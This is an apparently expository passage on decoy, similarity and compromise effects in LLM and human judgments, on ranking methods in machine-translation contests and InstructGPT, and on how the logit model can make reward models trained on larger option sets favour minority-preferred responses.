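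Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found a clearer effect when they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. For a nursing job, the target candidate had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care. The rival had six years of decision-making and three of patient care, and the prompt described both skills as equally important. The decoy had two years of decision-making and five of patient care, which made it worse than the target on both skills but better than the rival at patient care. They tested six occupations and averaged the results over every order of the candidates. The decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target for all six occupations, and GPT-4 for all but mechanical engineer. The average effect was larger in GPT-4.

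They then tested the decoy with every combination of qualifications. If the decoy was better than the target or the rival, they made it ineligible by taking away its work permit. A decoy that was worse than only one of the other two candidates generally helped that candidate, while a decoy that was worse than both made little difference. When the qualifications were years of experience, the effect was strongest if the target was better than the decoy on both skills. When they were academic degrees, it was strongest if the decoy had the same degree as the target, and this kind of decoy produced the effect that had been missing for mechanical engineers.

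The same map showed a compromise effect in GPT-4 and a much weaker one in GPT-3.5. When the added candidate had one year of experience in clinical decision-making and eight in patient care, the target became the middle option and GPT-4 chose it more often. When the added candidate was the most balanced of the three, GPT-4 chose the target less often. In GPT-3.5, a decoy of the same gender as the target had a stronger effect than one of the opposite gender, although gender was irrelevant to the job. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the attraction effect.

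The hiring study therefore reproduces the classic human results fairly closely, but it describes candidates by only two figures or two degrees, whereas a real recruiter reads CVs and meets people. Valkanova and Yordanov cite an experiment by Slaughter and colleagues (1999) in which people judged candidates from video, without numbers, and still showed an attraction effect. This is an exception to the many failures with pictures and descriptions, and a reason not to rule out decoys among written responses. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) also reports attraction and compromise effects in several GPT models, along with similarity and repulsion effects. The models' maps of where each effect occurs differed in places from human ones.

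### Near-copies and useless options

More recent work suggests that adding an option does not usually produce an attraction effect in a model. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their predictions in advance and made almost 300,000 calls to the model. Most tasks were to match a customer's message to the right category, such as one of 77 kinds of banking request.

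The experiment paired each message's correct category with the wrong one that Jev found most plausible, then added a third. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the odds between the first two should not change. Every kind of added category changed these odds by more than they varied between repeated calls. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability shifted them by about 0.2 on the logit scale. Similar categories generally shifted them more, by up to about 0.3, enough to move a probability of 70 per cent to 63 or 76.

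Adding a category similar to the wrong answer took probability from the wrong answer and so helped the correct one, which is a similarity effect. An attraction effect would have helped the wrong answer, and Rajput and colleagues rejected that prediction. But their added categories were only similar to the wrong answer and not worse than it on any set of attributes, so Jev might still respond to a true decoy as GPT-4 did.

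Adding a reworded copy of the wrong answer lowered the correct category's probability only from about 66 per cent to 64 per cent. A logit choice model that gave the copy the same score as the original would predict a fall to about 49 per cent. Nearly all of the copy's share came from the answer it duplicated. This is more sensible than the logit prediction, since rewording a wrong answer gives no reason to doubt the right one. Violating IIA is therefore not always a mistake, but it does mean that Jev's probabilities from different lists are not comparable.

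The odds shifted further when Rajput and colleagues lengthened the list to 255 options by adding unrelated categories. The typical shift reached about 1 on the logit scale, and accuracy fell from 85 to 81 per cent. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the shifts, but picking the option with the highest yes-probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than using an ordinary list.

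Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on a task with no correct answer. The models chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio that was worse than both. They scored each result as

2 / (1 + exp(|d|)),

where d is the change in the log-odds between the two original portfolios. A score of 1 means that the added portfolio changed nothing. The models' averages ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B) down to 0.12 for Gemma 4, with GPT-4o at 0.30 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.50. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 would mean that the odds had changed by a factor of about 15.

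Buchanan and Foster describe independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) as the axiom that models followed least well of the six they tested. Every model respected dominance, and nearly all ranked portfolios consistently. However, eleven of the twelve models scored even lower than on IIA when tested with two identical portfolios, where many almost always picked the same position or letter. The IIA scores are corrected for position, but the models with the strongest position bias also tended to have the largest IIA violations.

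These results seem to conflict with the hiring study, where a candidate who was worse than both others made little difference, but this may be because the two studies measured the effect differently. If a model is evenly split between two portfolios, a 15-fold change in the odds leads it to choose one about 94 per cent of the time. If it already chooses that portfolio 99 per cent of the time, the same change only raises the figure to 99.9 per cent. Consistent with this, Buchanan and Foster find that a model's order of preference is fairly stable while the strength of the preference is not. This matters most for a developer who trains on the judge's probabilities and not just its picks. Their score also does not record the direction of the change, so it cannot show whether the added portfolio helped the option it most resembled.

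The hiring and portfolio tests both limited the model's answer to a single letter, and Liu and He asked for ratings without an explanation. A judge that writes out its comparison before deciding might behave differently. It might identify the added option as irrelevant, or cite another option's clear advantage over the decoy as a reason to choose it, as some of Simonson's participants did.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

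Developers usually check an LLM judge by comparing its choices with those of human raters. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, creating a "digital twin" so that each person's choices could be compared with a model's. In one study, 501 people and their twins chose among printers, televisions and phone plans described by price and quality. Each chose once from a pair of options, once from a pair plus a decoy, and once from a pair plus an extreme option.

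People chose the target significantly more often when there was a decoy. Their twins, language models meant to imitate them, did not, and if anything chose it slightly less often. Adding an extreme option made no overall difference to people's choices, although the more attentive participants showed a compromise effect. It made the twins choose the middle option significantly less often. Some of this contrast may arise because the twins chose the target far more often than people did even when there were only two options, which left less room for an increase and more for a decrease.

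The direction of a model's error therefore depends on the model and the task. GPT-4 favoured the middle candidate in the hiring study, while the twins moved away from the middle product. GPT-4 also favoured the candidate who beat the decoy, while Jev's added categories lowered the probability of the answers they resembled. A developer cannot assume that an LLM judge has human biases and correct for those, or assume that mixing human and model judgments will cancel out the errors.

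People and models can also differ in the size of the error. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave people and 17 models the same pairs of products. They varied prices, ratings, product order and short sales messages such as "best seller", but did not test decoys. These changes moved people's choices by about 4 to 10 percentage points and some models' choices by more than 90.

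The twins' overall accuracy did not reveal these differences. They matched 58 per cent of people's choices from the pairs, 59 per cent when there was a decoy and 55 per cent when there was an extreme option, all better than chance. Accuracy was almost the same with the decoy as without it, even though people had moved towards the target and the twins had not.

A judge can agree more often with human raters because it shares their bias. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B, and a decoy then raises A's share by 9 percentage points, the average gain in the 1982 experiment, to 59 per cent. A judge that always picks A when the decoy is present will match 59 per cent of the raters' choices, while one that ignores the decoy and picks each response half the time will match 50 per cent. A developer who selects the judge with the higher agreement will therefore choose the one that the decoy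 affects more.

Agreement between raters and judge is also weak evidence about decoy effects, because both normally see the same set of options. If the set never changes, nobody can tell how either would have judged A and B without the third response. The hiring study and the Jev test avoided this problem by comparing each model's judgments with and without the added option.

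## Ranking many outputs at once in translation contests and in InstructGPT

Valkanova and Yordanov added a third candidate to see whether it would change a model's choice. Developers and contest organisers usually add options because a rater who reads several outputs together supplies more comparisons. For about ten years, raters in machine translation contests ranked five outputs at a time. OpenAI used sets of up to nine for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, before most developers settled on pairs.

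### Five translations at a time

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), now a conference, has compared translation systems every year since 2006. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) examined the 2010 evaluation in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*. Each rater saw a sentence, a human translation of it and the outputs of five randomly chosen systems, and ranked the five from best to worst, with ties allowed. The organisers entered the human translation as if it were another system, to catch raters who clicked without reading. They split each ranking into ten pairs, and a system's official score was the share of its pairs that it won or tied.

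A system could therefore do well by being compared with weak rivals. Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, gives an example with four systems, here called W, X, Y and Z, which every rater ranks in that order from best to worst. X happens to be compared with W three times and with Y and Z once each, so it wins two of its five comparisons (40 per cent). Y is compared with W and X once each and with Z twice, so it wins two of four (50 per cent). Y finishes above X, even though every rater thinks X is better.

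Something similar may have happened to two Czech systems in 2010. In the 81 rankings that included both, raters preferred CU-TectoMT 37 times and CU-Bojar 29 times, with 15 ties. Yet CU-Bojar had the higher official score, 65.6 per cent against 60.1. Bojar and colleagues could not tell whether CU-TectoMT had been unlucky in which other systems it was compared with or whether 81 rankings were too few to trust. A lead of 37 to 29 could easily be chance. They also checked whether systems scored lower when they were compared with the human translation more often. They did for English-to-German translation, with a correlation of −0.43, but across all languages it was only −0.11.

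The problem in Lopez's example comes from the averaging, not from a context effect. The same was true when response C moved B above A in the earlier example of five raters. Because the WMT translations were drawn at random, the same two can appear beside different sets of three others. This makes the data well suited to looking for real context effects, but neither Bojar and colleagues nor Lopez looked for them.

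From 2014 the organisers calculated the results with TrueSkill, a method from online gaming that accounts for the strength of each opponent. This corrects for a system being compared with strong competitors by chance, but it can't undo any influence that the other translations had on the rater.

### What to do with ties

The official score counted a tie as a win for both systems. WMT also published a score that counted only outright wins, and the two scores could rank a pair of systems in opposite orders. Bojar and colleagues proposed instead leaving ties out and dividing wins by wins plus losses, and the last row below uses that rule.

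| How ties count | CU-Bojar | PC-Trans |
|---|---|---|
| As wins | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| As comparisons not won | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| Left out | 56.7% | 56.6% |

CU-Bojar tied in about 21 per cent of its comparisons and PC-Trans in about 13 per cent. When ties are excluded, the two systems score the same.

Several WMT entrants used the same underlying software and produced similar translations, which raters would often mark as equal. If a tie counts as a win, such systems raise one another's scores. When people pick only a favourite, by contrast, near-copies split the vote, and a model trained on those choices may undervalue them. So whether resembling other entrants helps or hurts a system can depend on the scoring rule as well as on the raters.

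Raters sometimes gave identical translations different ranks. Bojar and colleagues found a Czech sentence that two systems had translated identically. The same rater ranked the two copies 2 and 5 on one occasion and 5 and 4 on another. The organisers later showed raters each distinct translation only once and gave its rank to every system that had produced it, as *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) explains. This also saved work, because that year's 32,499 rankings yielded 569,000 pairwise comparisons instead of about 325,000.

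### How far the raters agreed

WMT reported agreement as kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement statistic κ is 0 if raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. A comparison of two translations has three possible verdicts (better, worse or tied), and the organisers of the 2010 contest set chance agreement at a third. Excluding comparisons with the human translation, which almost always won, κ was 0.44 between different raters and 0.60 between a rater's first and second judgments of the same pair. Two raters therefore gave the same verdict about 63 per cent of the time, and raters repeated their own verdict about 73 per cent of the time.

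Raters agreed reasonably well only on sentences of up to about ten words, and half the sentences had 20 or more. Bojar and colleagues therefore recommended showing fewer translations at once or cutting long sentences into parts. But they had not measured the effect of the number of translations, and their one trial with pairs was discouraging. Six people compared CU-Bojar with CU-TectoMT on 63 sentences, without knowing which was which. They could prefer either translation, call both fine or call both wrong. All six agreed on only 24 per cent of the sentences. Two of the six were the systems' main developers, and each slightly preferred his own system.

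Lopez checked 25 contests from 2010 and 2011 for cycles, in which raters on balance preferred one system to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. He found cycles in more than half of the contests. No ranking can agree with all three results in a cycle. For French to English in 2010, even the best possible ranking contradicted head-to-head results whose margins totaled 61 judgments. The scoring rules that WMT and its critics had used produced worse rankings, with totals of 107 to 118. No single contradicted result had a margin above six judgments, however, so many of these cycles may be due to chance.

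A rater who ranks five translations and puts X above Y and Y above Z has also put X above Z, even if they never compared X and Z directly. If they had judged each pair separately, they might have chosen Z over X. Ranking hides such inconsistencies, so the ten pairs from one ranking are weaker evidence than ten separate judgments. Lopez lists other reasons why the pairs in WMT were not independent: raters judged consecutive sentences from the same document, some rankings were deliberate repeats, and many systems shared software.

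### Scoring translations one by one

In 2016 the organisers also tried direct assessment, partly to stop a system's score from depending on which other translations appeared on the screen. A rater sees one translation beside the human version and marks on a slider from 0 to 100 how well it conveys the same meaning. The organisers adjusted the scores for raters who were generally harsh or generous. They also included damaged copies of some translations and discarded the work of anyone who did not reliably score these lower. Only 49 per cent of the scores for meaning passed this check, and most of the rest came from careless or unsuitable crowd workers.

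In *Direct Assessment*, a presentation to the conference, Graham (2016) reported that the two methods gave very similar results, with correlations between systems' scores ranging from 0.92 to 0.997 across seven language pairs. Any context effects on raters had therefore mostly cancelled out in the final standings. Drawing the sets at random should have this effect, since each system appears in hundreds of different sets. Averaging helps a reward model less, because it learns from individual responses, and raters may see each response in only one set.

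Graham also estimated that direct assessment would take half as long or less, but nearly all the saving came from asking for fewer judgments. Each team had been supplying 100 batches of three rankings, which took about 500 minutes, whereas 500 separate scores would take about 150. The 100 batches contained 1,500 translations, so raters spent about 20 seconds on each, compared with 18 seconds for direct assessment. Graham acknowledged that the comparison was also unfair because only the rankings had benefited from merging duplicates.

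WMT adopted direct assessment the following year. Raters score each translation without the others on screen, but they can still remember earlier ones, since each batch contained 100 translations.

More recent work suggests that raters are at a disadvantage when they see only one translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time, mark errors in two side by side, and pick the better of two without marking errors. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. Agreement is measured on a scale like kappa's, and the last two rows show how often a translator who found the same error in both translations marked it the same way.

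| Measure | One at a time | Two, marking errors | Two, picking the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Same error marked alike, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | |
| Same error marked alike, English to German | 45% | 79% | |

Picking the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but hardly improved agreement. Marking errors side by side improved agreement more, at least for German, and made judgments much more consistent. A translator who sees the same mistake in both translations is unlikely to penalise one system and excuse the other, which is easy to do when the translations appear separately. Seeing the second translation therefore improves how people judge the first. Consistency rose even for systems that the translators had not seen together,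 from 27 to 47 per cent in Chinese to English and from 46 to 64 per cent in English to German.

Song and colleagues chose systems of similar quality, which partly explains the low agreement throughout. They never showed more than two translations at once. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) shows many translations of a document side by side, which helps evaluators mark errors faster. It recommends this format for future evaluations, so translation contests may go back to showing many outputs on one screen, a practice WMT gave up.

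### InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses

OpenAI's raters had longer texts to read. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company trained InstructGPT. A rater saw four to nine responses to a prompt, scored each from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and answered questions about it, such as whether it was toxic. The rater then ranked all the responses, with instructions that encouraged ties between those of similar quality.

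A ranking of K responses without ties contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses to read. Four responses give six pairs, and nine give 36. OpenAI turned every ranking into pairs and trained the reward model on them with the usual logit formula.

At first the developers shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together, as they would have done with separate judgments. The reward model then overfitted, meaning that it learned the particular training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Each response in a set of nine belongs to eight pairs, so in a single pass through the data the model adjusted itself to the same text up to eight times. The developers solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training batch and averaging over them:

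loss for one prompt = −[2 / K(K − 1)] × Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)),

where the sum runs over the pairs and σ turns a lead in score into the logit probability of being chosen. The model now makes one adjustment for the whole ranking. It also has to process each of the nine responses only once, instead of again for each pair, which saves a lot of computing.

The averaging gives 36 pairs from one prompt no more total weight than six from another. This is sensible because the pairs have so much in common, but it doesn't address context effects. The rater judged each pair in a set of nine with seven other responses in view, yet the training treats the pair as if the rater had seen only those two. That is safe if independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds for raters. If one odd response made another look better, the favoured response could win several pairs it would otherwise have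 lost, and these errors would all be in the same batch and in the same direction.

Raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A separate group, whose judgments OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, the 72.6 per cent figure corresponds to a κ of about 0.45, almost the same as in WMT 2010. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the treatment of ties differ. Ouyang and colleagues did not report whether raters agreed less when ranking nine responses than when ranking four, which would have been some evidence about the effect of a longer list.

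### Why later developers chose pairs

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports that most developers since then have used only comparisons between two responses. Meta chose this format mainly to make its prompts as varied as possible, according to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Meta's raters wrote a prompt, chose one of two responses, and indicated whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better.

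The table shows the trade for a developer who can pay raters to read 180 responses.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts covered | Pairs per prompt | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| 4 | 45 | 6 | 270 |
| 5 | 36 | 10 | 360 |
| 9 | 20 | 36 | 720 |

Sets of nine yield eight times as many pairs as sets of two but cover fewer than a quarter as many prompts. The reward model also has to work on new prompts, so 700 more pairs from the same 20 prompts may improve it less than 70 more prompts would. But writing prompts also takes time, so larger sets save more effort than the table suggests if raters have to write each prompt themselves, as Meta's did.

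*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) combines the two formats. The researchers asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to language models. Up to four models responded to each person's opening message, and the person scored each response on a slider from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two responses at every later turn.

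Four slider scores can be turned into six pairs, just like a ranking, and they also record how far apart the responses were. A ranking would not distinguish scores of 80 and 78 from scores of 80 and 20. But people use sliders differently, and their scores depend on the set of responses they see. Someone who gives the first response 90 and then finds a better one has only ten points left to show the difference, unless they go back and lower the first score. A developer comparing a 70 from one screen with a 75 from another faces the same problem as with the credibility ratings in Liu and He's experiment.

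### What a larger set costs

Ranking more responses always produces more pairs, but how much information those pairs add depends on how strongly the errors in one ranking are linked. If a rater misreads one of nine responses, up to eight pairs are wrong at once. Statisticians often estimate that n judgments whose errors all have a correlation of c with one another are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.1, the 36 pairs from nine responses are worth eight independent judgments and the six pairs from four responses are worth four. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth about 3.1 and 2.4, a difference that hardly justifies the extra reading.

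Researchers also disagree about whether turning rankings into pairs is a mistake. Tang and Feng (2025) argue in *Beyond Pairwise* that it risks distorting the preferences and discarding information. The risk is clearest when developers generate several responses and keep only the best and worst. InstructGPT's method loses less, since anyone with all the pairs from one prompt can reconstruct the ranking. Its weakness is that the formula treats those pairs as if they were separate choices.

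Fatigue is harder to quantify. In 2016 WMT's raters took an average of 5 minutes and 12 seconds for three rankings, or about 10 seconds for each pairwise comparison these produced, and the organisers limited the sentences to 30 words. Ranking five translations of a 20-word sentence means reading about 100 words, while ranking nine 200-word chatbot responses means reading 1,800. By the ninth response, a rater may not remember the second well enough to place it. The rater can mark the middle of the list as tied, skim, or go back and reread. A tie may then mean that two responses are equally good or only that the rater stopped trying to tell them apart, and the developer cannot tell which.

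Direct evidence on set size is scarce, but Dsouza and Kovatchev compared judging one chatbot response at a time with judging two. Their 33 raters, all from a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in both formats. When raters scored responses separately from 1 to 5, two raters' scores implied the same preference 54 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent agreement when they chose between the two directly. After correcting for chance, agreement was almost equal (κ = 0.38 and 0.40). Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that pairs are not easier to judge or less ambiguous, contrary to what developers often assume.

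But a rater's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own separate scores only 60 per cent of the time. In some of these mismatches the scores were tied on the five-point scale, and the choice contradicted the scores in only 12 per cent of cases. Other mismatches may be ordinary inconsistency, since WMT's raters also changed about a quarter of their verdicts when they repeated the same task. Dsouza and Kovatchev did not have raters repeat either format, so they cannot separate ordinary inconsistency from an effect of seeing the responses together.

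No published experiment appears to have tested sets larger than two by showing human raters the same chatbot responses in sets of, say, two, four and nine. Some screens in PRISM have four responses and others have two, but they come from different points in the conversation. The four responses also come from different models, while the two come from the same model, so a difference in how people scored them could have several causes. The case for four responses over two, or for two over nine, still rests on arithmetic and on evidence from sentences of about 20 words.

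## Training a reward model on one response against three

Training on larger option sets can make a reward model score responses wrongly, even when raters judge each response exactly as they would in a pair. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on choices between two responses and another on choices among four. About 70 per cent of the choices in both cases went to the same kind of response, yet the second model tended to give that kind the lower score. This happens because the logit formula assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which the raters' combined choices violate.

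### How the less popular response gets the higher score

The problem can arise with only three responses. Suppose A is accurate and long, A2 is a reworded copy of A, and B is brief. Sixty per cent of raters care only about accuracy, and 40 per cent care only about brevity. The accuracy raters like A and A2 equally, so half of them choose each. A and A2 therefore get 30 per cent of the choices each, and B gets 40 per cent. Xu and colleagues use the same numbers for two abstract types of message.

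Training looks for scores that reproduce these shares. In the logit model, the ratio of two shares equals the exponential of the difference in scores, so

r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.4 / 0.3) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

B gets the higher score, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B. If raters had seen only A and B, the shares would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and the same calculation would give r(B) − r(A) = ln(2/3) ≈ −0.41, which puts A ahead. With the scores from the set of three, the reward model predicts that A would win 43 per cent of direct comparisons with B.

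A lead of 0.29 is small, but the next stage of training can magnify it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that the trained language model's probability of producing a response is proportional to its original probability times exp(β × score), where β is larger when the penalty for changing the model is weaker. Suppose the original model gives accurate responses 80 per cent of the time. The error reduces this to 75 per cent when β is 1 and to 18 per cent when β is 10. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, the penalty becomes negligible as the dataset grows, so the trained model produces the minority's favourite almost every time. They prove that direct preference optimisation fails under the same condition.

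### When the majority loses

Suppose a set contains k accurate responses and m brief ones, and a share p of raters prefers accuracy. Each accurate response then gets p/k of the choices and each brief one gets (1 − p)/m. The brief responses score higher when p/k < (1 − p)/m, which simplifies to

p < k / (k + m).

The kind of response that most raters prefer loses when its share of the option set is larger than the share of raters who prefer it. In the example, accurate responses make up 67 per cent of the set, but only 60 per cent of raters prefer them.

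Developers usually draw the responses from a language model, so the mix varies from set to set. Let ζ be the probability that a response is accurate and n the number of responses in a set. A set with only one kind of response reveals nothing about which kind people prefer. Among sets with both kinds, accurate responses make up an average share of

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ).

Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, training favours the kind of response the minority prefers whenever p < F(ζ). If both kinds had equal scores, the logit model would predict that raters choose an accurate response from these mixed sets with probability F(ζ). If raters choose accurate responses less often than that, training lowers the score of accurate responses.

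For pairs, F(ζ) is always one half, because a pair with both kinds must contain one of each, so any majority is large enough. The table shows how the required majority rises when the language model gives accurate responses 80 per cent of the time.

| Responses in each set | Share of raters that accurate responses need to score higher |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 3 | More than 60% |
| 4 | More than 66% |
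| 5 | More than 70% |
| 9 | More than 77% |

The requirement rises because accurate responses compete mainly with one another. If the language model produced accurate and brief responses equally often, F(ζ) would be one half for any set size and the majority would always win. The failure is therefore a risk for developers whose model already gives most people what they want. The error could even reverse in the next round, because the retrained model would produce mostly brief responses, which would then split the vote.

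Some systems routinely collect choices from larger sets. Xu and colleagues mention customer-service tools in which a language model suggests several replies and a human agent selects one or writes their own.

### The Oppenheimer experiment

To test the problem on real text, Xu and colleagues used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 added information such as Oppenheimer's role in the Manhattan Project. They collected 200 responses from each model, half for training and validation and half for testing. One training set had 800 pairs, each with one response from each model. The other had 800 sets of four responses, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

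GPT-4 also served as the raters. For each set, the researchers told it either that it wanted a concise answer, with probability 0.3, or that it wanted to learn more, with probability 0.7. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70 per cent of the time, whether the set contained two responses or four. The researchers then trained reward models, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

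The reward model trained on pairs nearly always scored GPT-4's response higher and matched about 70 per cent of the test choices. It could hardly have done better, because it had no information about which raters wanted brevity. The model trained on sets of four usually scored GPT-3.5's response higher and matched fewer than 50 per cent of the choices.

The formula explains the difference. If GPT-4's response wins 70 per cent of pairs, the logit model predicts that adding two more GPT-4 responses will cut the GPT-3.5 share from 30 to 12.5 per cent. The share stayed near 30 per cent, so training raised the GPT-3.5 score to account for it. (The paper's own illustration has this backwards. It claims that under IIA two more informative responses would raise a concise response's share from 2/5 to 2/3, but the formula gives 2/11.)

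The experiment was close to the point where the failure would not occur. GPT-4 responses made up 75 per cent of each set and had 70 per cent of the support. The formula predicts that they would have kept the higher score if each set had contained two of them instead of three, which would have lowered their share to 67 per cent, or if 80 per cent of the raters had wanted more information.

Xu and colleagues report results for only this prompt, though they mention that other prompts gave similar results. They simulated two sharply different kinds of rater, whereas many real raters want some accuracy and some brevity. Every set of four responses also had the same mix, three of the popular kind and one of the other. The experiment is good evidence that a full-sized reward model makes the error the algebra predicts, but it cannot show how often real preference data meet the condition for that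 error.

### Consistent raters with different tastes

In the three-response example, accuracy raters prefer A to B and brevity raters prefer B to A, whether or not A2 is present. Adding A2 still lowers the ratio of A's share to B's from 3:2 to 3:4. This is a similarity effect, and it arises only because the data pool people with different tastes.

Pooled choices can depart from the logit model even when every rater follows it exactly. Suppose accuracy raters score A and A2 at 10 and B at 0, and brevity raters do the reverse. An accuracy rater would then choose B from the three about twice in 100,000 times. Each rater's odds between A and B would be the same with or without A2. Yet a group of 60% accuracy raters and 40% brevity raters would still produce shares of almost exactly 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The error comes from fitting one set of scores to all the raters, so training them to be more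 careful would not remove it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' judgments but is not given to the reward model. Here the hidden context is the rater's taste. A reward model that received each rater's taste as an input could give A and A2 high scores for one group and low scores for the other, and an extra copy would do no harm. Hidden context can also arise with a single rater. Someone who wants detailed answers at work and short ones on the bus would produce the same data.

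Choices from larger sets can be more informative than choices from pairs. A 60–40 split between A and B could come from two groups with firm tastes or from one group of people who are all unsure. If the unsure people all follow the same logit model, adding A2 lowers B's share from 40 to 25 per cent, whereas with two firm groups it stays at 40. Halpern and colleagues cite a theoretical result that asking for the best of three can, under certain conditions, reveal almost everything about how tastes vary in a population. Models that drop IIA are designed to use this information, but the logit formula treats B's unchanged share as evidence that B is better.

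### Turning choices and rankings into pairs

Since pairs give the right answer here, a developer might collect choices from larger sets and convert them into pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that this could be more robust, though they warn that it may have other flaws. Whether it works depends on which pairs the developer makes.

The obvious way to record a single choice is to count the winner as preferred to each loser. Of every 100 raters, 30 choose A, 40 choose B and 30 choose A2. Those who choose A2 also prefer A to B, but their choice does not show it. The record for A against B is therefore 30 to 40, and B's lead is again ln(4/3).

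This is true of any fixed set of responses. If raters choose response i a total of N(i) times, then i beats each other response j in N(i) pairs and loses to it in N(j). Scores of ln N(i) reproduce each pair's win rate exactly. The logit model learns the same scores from the original choices, so converting those choices to pairs does not remove the error.

Full rankings contain the missing information. An accuracy rater ranks A and A2 above B, in either order, and a brevity rater puts B first. If the developer uses all three pairs from each ranking, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, A beats B 60 times and loses 40 times. A2 has the same record against B, and A and A2 each win half of their comparisons with each other. The fitted lead of A over B is ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41, the same as when raters see only A and B.

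| What the developer trains on | A against B, per 100 raters | Predicted share for A in a pair with B |
|---|---|---|
| The choice from all three | | 43% |
| Winner against each loser | 30 to 40 | 43% |
| Winner against one random loser | 15 to 20 | 43% |
| All pairs from full rankings | 60 to 40 | 60% |
| Best against worst | 30 to 20 | 60% |
| Full rankings, Plackett–Luce | | 67% |

Pairing only the best response with the worst also gives the right answer here, because each rater's best and worst are always of different kinds. But it discards the middle response, so it loses any information about whether A or A2 is the better version.

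The Plackett–Luce formula, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, gets the order right but exaggerates the gap. If w is exp(r(A) − r(B)), the best fit satisfies

1.2 = 2w / (2w + 1) + 0.6w / (w + 1),

which gives w = 2. The first choice in each ranking pulls the score of A down, as before. But brevity raters have already removed B by the second choice, so only accuracy raters still choose between B and an accurate response, and all of them put B last. This pulls the score of A up too far.

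A developer who wants to use larger sets with the ordinary pairwise formula therefore has to collect full rankings. Asking only for a favourite is quicker, but it leaves out the comparisons that correct the error.

### Near-copies in data made of pairs

Using all pairs works in this example because one set of scores fits every comparison exactly. When no set of scores can do that, near-copies may still change the result, because the scores rank responses by average win rate, as Siththaranjan and colleagues identified. Training adjusts each response's score until its average predicted win rate matches the average in the data (apart from a small penalty for extreme scores). A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by average win rate. A near-copy adds an opponent to that average, which can change the order.

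Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three responses, here called P, Q and R. Forty per cent of raters tend to rank them P, Q, R, 30 per cent R, P, Q, and the remaining 30 per cent Q, R, P. P beats Q in 64 per cent of comparisons, Q beats R in 64 per cent, and R beats P in 55 per cent. The developer then adds an exact copy of R.

| Response | Average win rate before | Average win rate after |
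|---|---|---|
| P | 54% | 51% |
| Q | 50% | 55% |
| R | 46% | 47% |
| Copy of R | | 47% |

The copy is another opponent that Q usually beats and P usually loses to, so Q overtakes P, even though everyone judged only pairs.

Exact copies are easy to find and merge, as in the translation contests. Paraphrases are harder, and Halpern and colleagues expect many of them, because a language model tends to give the same few answers in different words. The number of paraphrases then reflects how the model writes and how the developer filtered the responses, as well as what people prefer.

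Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in a space of possible responses, and its weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In an example with points at three corners of a square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third point cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. The other two weights change slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

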